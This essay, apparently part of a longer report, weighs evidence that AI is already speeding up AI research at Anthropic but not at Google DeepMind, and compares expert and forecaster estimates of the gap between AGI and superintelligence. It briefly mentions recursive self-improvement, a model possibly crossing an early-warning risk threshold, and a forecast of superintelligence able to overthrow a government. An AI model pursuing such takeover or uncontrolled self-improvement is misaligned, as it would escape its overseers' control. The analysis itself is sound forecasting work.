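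Some people who expect AI to change the world slowly still expect AI itself to improve quickly. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, for example, call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on what AI can do. They also take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but don't assume that this would lead to superintelligence.

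Their argument about effects is compatible with a short gap. If ASI arrived one year after AGI, and hospitals, courts and factories then took twenty years to make full use of it, the gap would still be one year. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* has a small example of this kind of delay. In the United States, a key meeting on authorising the first Covid vaccine took place almost a month after the trial results, possibly because regulators had to give at least 15 days' public notice. This delayed the vaccine's use, but scientists already knew how to make it.

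AI's abilities have already grown faster than its effects to some extent. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported that AI had made no difference to their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years, though AI improved enormously in that time.

AI can also have large effects on society during a long gap. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a given AI task will fall at least fourfold a year if current trends continue. At that rate, a task that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and less than $1,000 in ten. Many more people could then afford to use the best AI, even if it never became more capable than it is now.

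Slow adoption of AI can lengthen the gap by reducing the money available for chips. Cunningham and colleagues note that if progress still depends on computing power, even minor obstacles to using AI will slow revenue growth and therefore the development of later systems. The effect may be weak at first, because investors fund much of AI companies' spending, but they will presumably expect revenue from customers eventually.

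Adoption also gives AI experience. An AI that has never helped run a school can't learn from its own mistakes in that work, and this matters most in fields where feedback is slow. If organisations keep AI out of such work for years, AI may take longer to surpass people at it.

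## What has been measured inside AI companies

One reason given for counting progress towards superintelligence as zero before AGI arrives is the claim that AI can't begin the research that leads to superintelligence until it is an AGI. The best evidence on this comes from AI companies, which know how fast their models improve and how much of the work AI does. In 2026, evidence from Anthropic suggested that AI was already making research much faster, while evidence from Google DeepMind was mixed.

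### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed check is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

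METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This conclusion applies to well-specified tasks, which software or a language model can grade. METR may be wrong about messier work, and some of its team disagreed about parts of the assessment.

Most of the public evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts results from many benchmarks on one scale. Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. A post in *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) re-plots METR's chart and gives the new trend as 29 points a year, so the old one was presumably about 15.

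| Estimate | Pace of progress, compared with before |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 no surprise |
| index scores of Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| the same, with other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| with models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| dprkay's version, with a one-off jump | 1.63 times after the jump |

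The last row is included because a single jump can look like a lasting speedup when there is only a year of data. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) explains that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could argue that progress jumped once, with the Mythos models, and then continued at the old pace. The unreleased models that METR included don't fit that pattern, but they fit a jump followed by a smaller acceleration fairly well. The difference matters because a jump happens only once.

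METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's older scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent progress, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. Other companies may also simply have sped up less.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If progress is 1.9 times as fast, AI would account for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, making progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Lifland and colleagues used the same figure in their November forecast. With METR's lower estimate of 1.4, the same calculation gives 1.3.

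The 80% is the weakest number in the assessment, at least for anyone outside METR and Anthropic. METR is confident that Anthropic's training compute didn't grow fast enough to explain the acceleration, but that doesn't show that AI caused it. In April, Epoch AI found that three of four measures of AI progress had sped up since 2023, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. These models had improved about two to three times as fast as other models. METR's baseline period includes months before reasoning models existed, so part of the later acceleration might be due to them. METR thinks causes other than AI probably contributed in late 2025.

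The information readers can't see includes METR's reasons for attributing most of the current acceleration to AI. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, telling METR that it wanted to avoid helping its competitors. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models. One member of the METR team had received a job offer from Anthropic and declined it. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

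In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was making its research faster, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was worded less confidently, and that METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the indicators in it. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR told readers the public version understated the acceleration. Anthropic's public estimate was lower than METR's, which is evidence against the suspicion that Anthropic wanted to look faster than it was shortly before selling shares to the public.

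METR measured people working faster with AI's help, not AI running the research. It found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though Anthropic's researchers had seen "signs of life".

### How much faster the researchers would have to be

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made researchers much more than twice as fast. Cotra (2026) estimates how much faster in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

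Progress comes from better algorithms and more computing power for training. Suppose each used to contribute half. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must improve three times as fast for the rate of progress to double, because half of 3 plus half of 1 is 2. Cotra considers 2.5 to 3 times reasonable, but widens the range to 2 to 3 times because AI may not have caused all of the acceleration.

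Better algorithms need both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and computing power for experiments has grown no faster than before, research output rises with the square root of labour. Two to three times the output then requires four to nine times the labour. Cotra raises this to about ten times, because faster research also uses up the easy ideas faster.

Anthropic's staff reported a speed-up of about 12 times with an unreleased model. The two numbers agree well, but both are uncertain. If labour has a weight of a third, as in Ho and Whitfill's calculation, increasing output two to three times would take 8 to 27 times the labour. If Anthropic's progress is 1.4 times as fast, Cotra's method gives only about three times the labour, before any allowance for ideas becoming harder to find.

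People are also bad at judging how much AI helps them. In a May survey by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. METR thought even these answers might be too high. The same month, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey in its February risk report. The sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR concluded that the results were weak evidence about the overall level of risk.

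### Why the share of code is a poor measure

Companies more often publish how much of their code AI writes. At Anthropic, Claude wrote over 90% of the changes merged into the main codebase by November 2026. Thompson also logged a twelvefold rise in merged changes, from about 2,500 a day in May to over 30,000 a day in September. At the time, Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before.

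The share of code written by AI doesn't measure how long the whole project took. Suppose coding is 40% of a research project and AI makes it ten times faster, while everything else takes as long as before. The project would then take 60% + 4% = 64% of the old time, making it about 1.6 times faster (1 ÷ 0.64). If AI wrote the code instantly, the project would still be only 1.67 times faster. To make it twice as fast, even with instant coding, the team would have to do the other 60% of the work 1.2 times as fast.

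AI might write all of the code in each of these cases, so a figure of 100% is compatible with quite different research speeds. Research might not speed up at all if people spend as long checking the code as they once spent writing it.

The amount of code is hard to interpret too. Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and said that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In the example above, a team that finishes its projects 1.6 times faster merges only 1.6 times as much code a day, if each project needs the same amount. An eightfold rise therefore means that projects go much faster than that or contain much more code. Extra code per project probably explains a large part of the rise, because when code takes almost no effort to produce, people ask for programs they would never have bothered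 to write.

Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, still tried to work out what the eightfold rise implies. If the new code is as good and as concise as the old, coding agents alone would more than double a researcher's output under every standard economic model Kwa tried. For example, if code has a 40% weight in a researcher's output and other work has 60%, eight times the code gives 8^0.4, or about 2.3, times the output. The assumption about quality is doubtful, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the conclusion.

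Engineers and researchers describe much the same limit as the example. Anthropic's engineers said in October that coding was no longer the bottleneck in their research, and one researcher told METR that the only bottlenecks were ideas and computing power. More code will therefore speed up Anthropic's research less and less.

### Google DeepMind's steady trend

Google DeepMind also has AI writing most of its production code, but it reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) reports that the company's internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company credited to more computing power and greater investment.

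DeepMind also found that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer the AI or contribute to the work. This is a better measure than the share of code because it shows whether people were involved. But it doesn't show how long they spent, so a change that needed a minute of steering counts the same as one that needed a day of work.

A steady index is stronger evidence against a speed-up. It doesn't prove that AI contributed nothing, since progress might have slowed without it as ideas got harder to find. But METR assessed Anthropic by whether the trend had changed, and DeepMind had no such change to report.

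About a month later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior DeepMind executive, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains, in an interview reported by The News International on 29 November. This seems to conflict with the October finding. He may have been referring to newer models, or counting any use of AI in building models, including uses that only keep progress on trend. An interview remark is much weaker evidence than an index, so the October data deserve more weight until DeepMind publishes new figures.

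The two companies may really differ, since Anthropic's staff may use AI more, or use it on work that had been holding them up. The indexes also differ, and no outside group has examined DeepMind's the way METR examined Anthropic's. It would be a mistake to apply one company's figure of 2 to AI research in general.

### Work that is harder to grade

Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own research, and Epoch staff graded the results by hand. None of the models reached the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. In the research tasks, models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt. They had trouble picking out the most important findings and preferred their own work to better work by people.

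GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% of the standard and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmarks. A related index is the main public evidence for Anthropic's acceleration. If two models with similar scores can differ by 17 percentage points at real research, a rising score is an uncertain guide to how much a model's research has improved.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tests a narrower skill, whether a model can tell which of two proposals for AI safety research is better. On 92 pairs, the best model agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. Random guessing would reach 60% about one time in thirty, so the top score among several models might be partly luck. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November, two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it, which gives no sign that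 this skill is improving as fast as the models' mathematics.

These results fit METR's account better than they seem to, because AI can make research faster while people choose the experiments and judge the results, as long as those tasks don't take up most of the time. But if they make up a quarter of the work and AI doesn't help with them, research can't go more than four times as fast, however good AI becomes at the rest. Research can exceed that limit only if AI acquires the judgement it lacks on both tests.

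### What this means for a zero before AGI

AI now appears to have started speeding up AI research before AGI. METR's estimate would have to be badly wrong for AI to have had no effect at Anthropic, and Thompson's countdown to AGI was still below 100% at the time. DeepMind's data show that the effect isn't universal, but an effect anywhere is enough to defeat a causal argument for counting no progress towards superintelligence before AGI.

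METR had made a similar objection to Anthropic in May. It said that the company, in arguing that its models posed little risk, had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it completely. An index that starts only at AGI leaves out the same possibility. By November, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considered it plausible that Anthropic's models had already, in July, crossed the company's early warning threshold for this kind of research.

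A speed-up before AGI is different from an intelligence explosion. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) considers METR's findings strong evidence that AI will fully automate AI research sooner than he had expected, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating until it reaches superintelligence. He thinks that a doubling in speed without a serious shortage of computing power rules out the strictest versions of the compute bottleneck, but that a milder bottleneck could still appear later.

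Davidson also responds to people who doubt METR's 80%. If AI didn't cause the faster progress, then the same research effort must be producing more progress than before, which would also strengthen a feedback loop once AI does the research. The faster progress would still be evidence about the loop, but about a different part of it.

These measurements can't determine the ASI score, because nobody knows how much more research superintelligence would take. Released models may also be a poor guide to the pace of progress. Anthropic says it deliberately held back Claude Fable 5.2's skill at some of the tasks that most directly speed up AI development, keeping it at about the level of an earlier model. A tracker that keeps its ASI score at zero could print the speed-up at each company beside it, along with the uncertainty. It could list perhaps 1.3 to 1.7 times because of AI at Anthropic, and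 no significant change at Google DeepMind as of October.

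## What experts and forecasters expect

Most published forecasts give a date for AGI or for superintelligence, but not both, so they don't estimate the gap between them.

### Surveys of AI researchers

In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom report an early survey that asked about the interval between AGI and superintelligence. They contacted 549 people in 2012 and 2013, and 170 replied. They asked respondents to assume that AI would at some point be able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person, and then to estimate the probability that AI would greatly surpass every human in most professions within 2 years of that point, and within 30 years.

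| Group | Replies | Median chance within 2 years | Median chance within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| people at two conferences on AGI | 72 of 111 | 15% | 90% |
| people at a conference on the philosophy of AI | 43 of 88 | 10% | 60% |
| members of the Greek AI association | 26 of about 250 | 5% | 55% |
| the 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 5% | 50% |
| everyone | 170 of 549 | 10% | 75% |

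The bottom row, which people usually quote, is heavily influenced by attendees of the AGI conferences, who gave more than two-fifths of the replies and were far more confident than any other group. The most-cited researchers thought the chance of superintelligence within 30 years was about even.

AI Impacts put a similar question to AI researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023, but with a much higher starting point. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, describes the last two rounds. The starting point was unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the end point was AI "vastly better than humans at all professions". The 2023 round had 2,778 respondents, a response rate of 15%, but each person saw only some of the questions. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports 282 answers to this one.

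In the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys of AI researchers, the median chance of superintelligence within two years of human-level AI was 10% each time. The median chance within 30 years was 50% in 2016 and 60% in both later surveys, according to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) and the 2023 results. These answers are close to those the most-cited authors gave a decade earlier. Between 2022 and 2023, researchers moved their date for human-level AI from 2060 to 2047, but their median answers about superintelligence didn't change. They seem to have concluded from ChatGPT that AGI was closer, but not that superintelligence would follow it sooner.

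Neither survey asked for the median gap between AGI and superintelligence, but drawing a straight line between each survey's two answers gives a rough estimate of about 19 years for Müller and Bostrom's whole sample and about 24 years for the 2023 researchers. Both estimates would be somewhat shorter if the probability rose faster at first.

The wording of the AI Impacts question affects the result. A note in the question defines "vastly better" as either vastly more capable or vastly cheaper, so a machine that matched people at a hundredth of the cost would count, though few definitions of ASI would include it. The question also starts from AI that beats human workers at every task, which would already be an ASI by Thompson's definition. The gap would be longer if measured from an AGI at the level of the median human.

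AI Impacts also asked 299 other respondents in 2023 about the argument for an intelligence explosion. Of these, 29% thought the argument was likely to be broadly correct, 47% thought it was unlikely to be, and the rest thought the chances were about even.

Even the latest of these answers date from October 2023, before reasoning models. In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues still treated that round as the most recent large survey of experts.

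### Forecasting platforms and models

On Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, casens (2021) asked how many months would pass between the creation of a "weak" AGI and the first superintelligent AI. The median forecast was 42 months in November 2024, when 283 people had answered, 30 months in July 2025, and 33 months in late October 2025. In July, users gave a 25% chance of a gap under about 8 months, a 25% chance of one over 10 years, and a 12% chance of one over 50 years.

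Metaculus' *After a weak AGI is created, how many months will it be* (2020) has the same starting point but ends at a superintelligent "oracle", an AI that answers questions. As of October 2025, the median forecast was 22 months.

Metaculus users therefore expected a gap several times shorter than AI researchers did. Different starting points can't explain this. Weak AGI is a lower threshold than AI that beats workers at every task, so the users' gap should be longer. The two groups disagree unless the users' definition of superintelligence is much easier to meet. The Metaculus forecasts can't show which group is right, because nobody can score the answers until superintelligence exists.

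Superintelligence might follow AGI quickly if AI progress speeds up. In a small pilot with the Forecasting Research Institute, METR (2025) asked 8 experts in AI forecasting and 10 "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, whether AI progress would at least triple in speed for some two-year period before 2029. The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. Assuming AI had already outperformed human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month, the medians were 20.5% and 18%.

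Even after imagining AI that beats researchers at month-long projects, both the experts and the superforecasters thought a tripling unlikely. The experts put its probability above 50% only if a panel of specialists agreed that AI could replace human researchers. This is weak evidence because there were only 18 participants, and METR's later finding that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled makes the superforecasters' original estimate of 8% look low.

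The table compares the forecasts of the interval itself, including three from people who model takeoff.

| Forecast | Date | Starting milestone | End milestone | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom | 2012–13 | most professions, as well as a typical human | greatly surpasses every human in most professions | 10% within 2 years, 75% within 30 |
| AI Impacts, first round | 2016 | every task, better and more cheaply than workers | vastly better (or cheaper) at all professions | 10% within 2 years, 50% within 30 |
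| Grace and colleagues | 2022 and 2023 | the same | the same | 10% within 2 years, 60% within 30 |
| Davidson's report | 2023 | virtually all cognitive tasks, as well as a professional | very significantly better than people at virtually all of them | probably under 1 year |
| Kokotajlo and Lifland, for *AI 2027* | April 2025 | superhuman coder | ASI | median of about 1 year |
| casens, on Metaculus | October 2025 | weak AGI | first superintelligent AI | median of 33 months |
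| Metaculus, oracle question | October 2025 | weak AGI | superintelligent oracle | median of 22 months |
| AI Futures, Lifland's own view | December 2025 | Automated Coder | ASI | 30% within 1 year, 60% within 3 |

The answers depend more on who gave them than on the thresholds used. AI researchers who work on other problems expect the gap between AGI and superintelligence to last decades, while people who model takeoff expect a few years or less. The modellers have thought about the question for much longer, but they may be a biased sample, because people who find a fast takeoff implausible are unlikely to spend years modelling one.

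### Forecasts made in 2026

Nearly all of the best-known forecasts of 2026 are about when AGI will arrive, rather than when superintelligence would follow. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports on the largest panel. In April and May, the institute asked when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. This is a demanding AGI milestone. The median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

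These dates are for when most of the institute's own panellists would agree that such AI exists, which could be some time after it arrives. They also assume that this happens before 2100, and the median panellist put the chance of that at 80%. An expert who held both median views would give a 40% chance by 2050 (80% × 50%). The year with an even chance overall would be in the late 2050s, since the median expert put the 75% point at 2065.

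The panel has also been too cautious about the near future. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* covers a survey from late 2025, in which the median expert expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to reach 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. In the spring survey, the median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would complete software tasks of 3.4 hours with 80% reliability. While that survey was still open, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. These results are a reason to suspect that the panel's dates are too late, but they don't refute a date of 2050, since benchmarks are only a rough guide to AGI.

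Legg and Hassabis, both of Google DeepMind, give forecasts only for AGI, not for superintelligence. According to AI Futures, Legg has since 2001 given human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2028. Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (November 2026) reports his latest estimate, which he called provisional. According to Kanchwala, Hassabis expected as of October that AGI, by his own much stricter definition, would arrive within two to three years.

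Forecasters at the group Sentinel gave a central estimate of 2039 for the arrival of ASI, with a range from 2028 to 2050. Sentinel defined ASI as AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task. The forecasters assumed no catastrophe and no deliberate slowdown.

Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, shortened his forecast during the autumn. Earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI to equal the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030, possibly as early as 2027. His main reasons are AI's progress in fields where answers are easy to check, such as mathematics, and evidence that AI is already speeding up AI research.

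Patel's forecast comes closer than the others to covering the gap between AGI and superintelligence, because he expects automated research to compress a great deal of progress into a single year. But it starts from an automated AI researcher rather than from AGI, and it ends at Thompson's fairly low threshold for superintelligence. Patel also doesn't think today's AI is close to AGI. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he says he has argued for a year and a half that models lack basic learning abilities, which limits their usefulness at work. If he is right on both counts, AI could go from well short of AGI to expert level in every field in one burst, with hardly any time between AGI and superintelligence by that threshold.

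Two weeks later, Patel hosted a debate between Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a former Epoch AI researcher (*AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel, 2026). Erdil gives about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029, and his median date for full automation is 2040. Kokotajlo puts the chance of such an explosion above 50% and expects superintelligence in 2027. Erdil's two figures concern different events, so we can't infer from them what gap he expects between AGI and superintelligence. Full automation might come years after superintelligence if robots are slow to arrive, or before it if there is no explosion.

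In an interview (Patel, 2026), Paul Christiano gives a one in three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government will arrive within a year if nobody slows down. This is compatible with the gradual takeoff he argued for in 2018, since a takeoff that began several years ago could also end in 2027.

Lambert (2026) expects fast progress but does not expect it to lead to ASI. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, he predicts that within a few years AI will be superhuman at the engineering needed to run large numbers of AI chips. He thinks this will make experiments much easier without making the models dramatically different in nature. On this view, good ideas are the scarce input, and AI could automate most of the engineering at an AI company without superintelligence being near.

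| Forecaster | Date in 2026 | Milestone | Forecast | Part of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute panel | April–May | better than top professionals in non-physical work | 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters), if before 2100 | AGI only |
| Hassabis | October | AGI with the full range of human cognition | within 2 to 3 years | AGI only |
| Legg | November | minimal AGI | 65% before 2028 | AGI only |
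| Sentinel | during the year | much better than the best human at every cognitive task | 2039 | ASI only |
| Christiano | November | superintelligence able to overthrow the government | 1 in 3 within a year | ASI only |
| Patel | November | equal to the best experts in every field | by 2030 | ASI, by a low threshold |
| Erdil | November | explosion yielding AI better than any expert | 20% before 2029 | ASI only |
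| Erdil | November | full automation | 2040 | neither end exactly |

### Why the dates can't be subtracted

It is tempting to take a median date for ASI, subtract a median date for AGI and call the result the expected gap. This can go badly wrong even when both dates come from one person. Suppose a forecaster considers three futures equally likely:

| Future | AGI | ASI | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| first | 2028 | 2038 | 10 years |
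| second | 2032 | 2033 | 1 year |
| third | 2050 | 2051 | 1 year |
| **median** | **2032** | **2038** | **1 year** |

Subtracting the forecaster's median date for AGI from the median date for superintelligence gives six years, but the forecaster's median gap is one year. The two dates come from different possible futures, and none of the futures the forecaster has in mind has a six-year gap.

Subtracting one group's AGI date from another group's ASI date can give an absurd result. Sentinel's 2039 for ASI and the expert panel's 2050 for AGI would put ASI 11 years before AGI. The panel judged when its members would agree about a commercially available system, while Sentinel assumed a world without slowdowns, and the two groups might also disagree about AI.

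The wording of a question can change forecasts by more than the gap itself. In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues asked some researchers when machines would outperform people at every task, and others when they would do so at every occupation. An occupation is roughly a set of tasks, so the answers should have been close. The combined forecast reached 50% in 2047 for tasks and in 2116 for occupations. The researchers asked about occupations had first considered particular jobs, such as surgeon and lorry driver, which may have reminded them how much some jobs involve.

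Researchers' answers also implied later dates when they were asked for the probability of a milestone by a fixed year than when they were asked for the year it would reach a fixed probability. They gave AI a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task within 34 years in the first format and within 17 years in the second. The questions about the gap all used the first format, asking for probabilities within 2 and 30 years. If the same effect applies to them, researchers would have given shorter gaps if asked directly for the number of years.

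Putting many people's forecasts on one chart requires a common definition, which may not fit every forecast. FutureSearch used "most purely cognitive labor" as the shared threshold when it compared how well-known forecasters had changed their dates, and conceded that this was a bit of a stretch for some of them.

### Who has a stake in the answer

Several of these forecasters would gain if people believed powerful AI was close. Legg and Hassabis help run a company that is trying to build AGI, and Christiano recently joined OpenAI's board, though he gave the interview as a private citizen. Gizmodo contrasts the Forecasting Research Institute's experts with company leaders such as Mark Zuckerberg, who has called superintelligence "in sight" while Meta spends billions of dollars on it.

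A financial interest doesn't show that a forecast is wrong. Legg's forecast of 2028 dates from years before he co-founded DeepMind, so the company can't have been the reason for it, but people who expect AGI early are more likely to start such companies. Erdil co-founded Mechanize, which aims to automate all work, and would presumably benefit if investors expected that to happen soon. Yet in an April 2025 interview with Patel, he and his co-founder put AGI three decades away, and his dates are still later than most in the debate. Patel has disclosed that he invested in Mechanize.

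Forecasters outside the AI companies can have a different kind of stake in the answer. Kokotajlo's best-known work, *AI 2027*, has a year in its title, and Bostrom was writing a book about superintelligence when he and Müller sent out their questionnaire, a fact they disclosed to recipients. The researchers in the AI Impacts surveys have less to gain from any particular answer, but Grace and colleagues point out that expertise in AI research isn't expertise in forecasting. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* compares five kinds of expert and similarly concludes that each group has its own weaknesses and that none of the forecasts seems especially reliable.

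Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. The Forecasting Research Institute could meet that standard while surveying the same people repeatedly to track how their views change. It could ask them how long after AGI they expect ASI to arrive, a question missing from the results it published in June.
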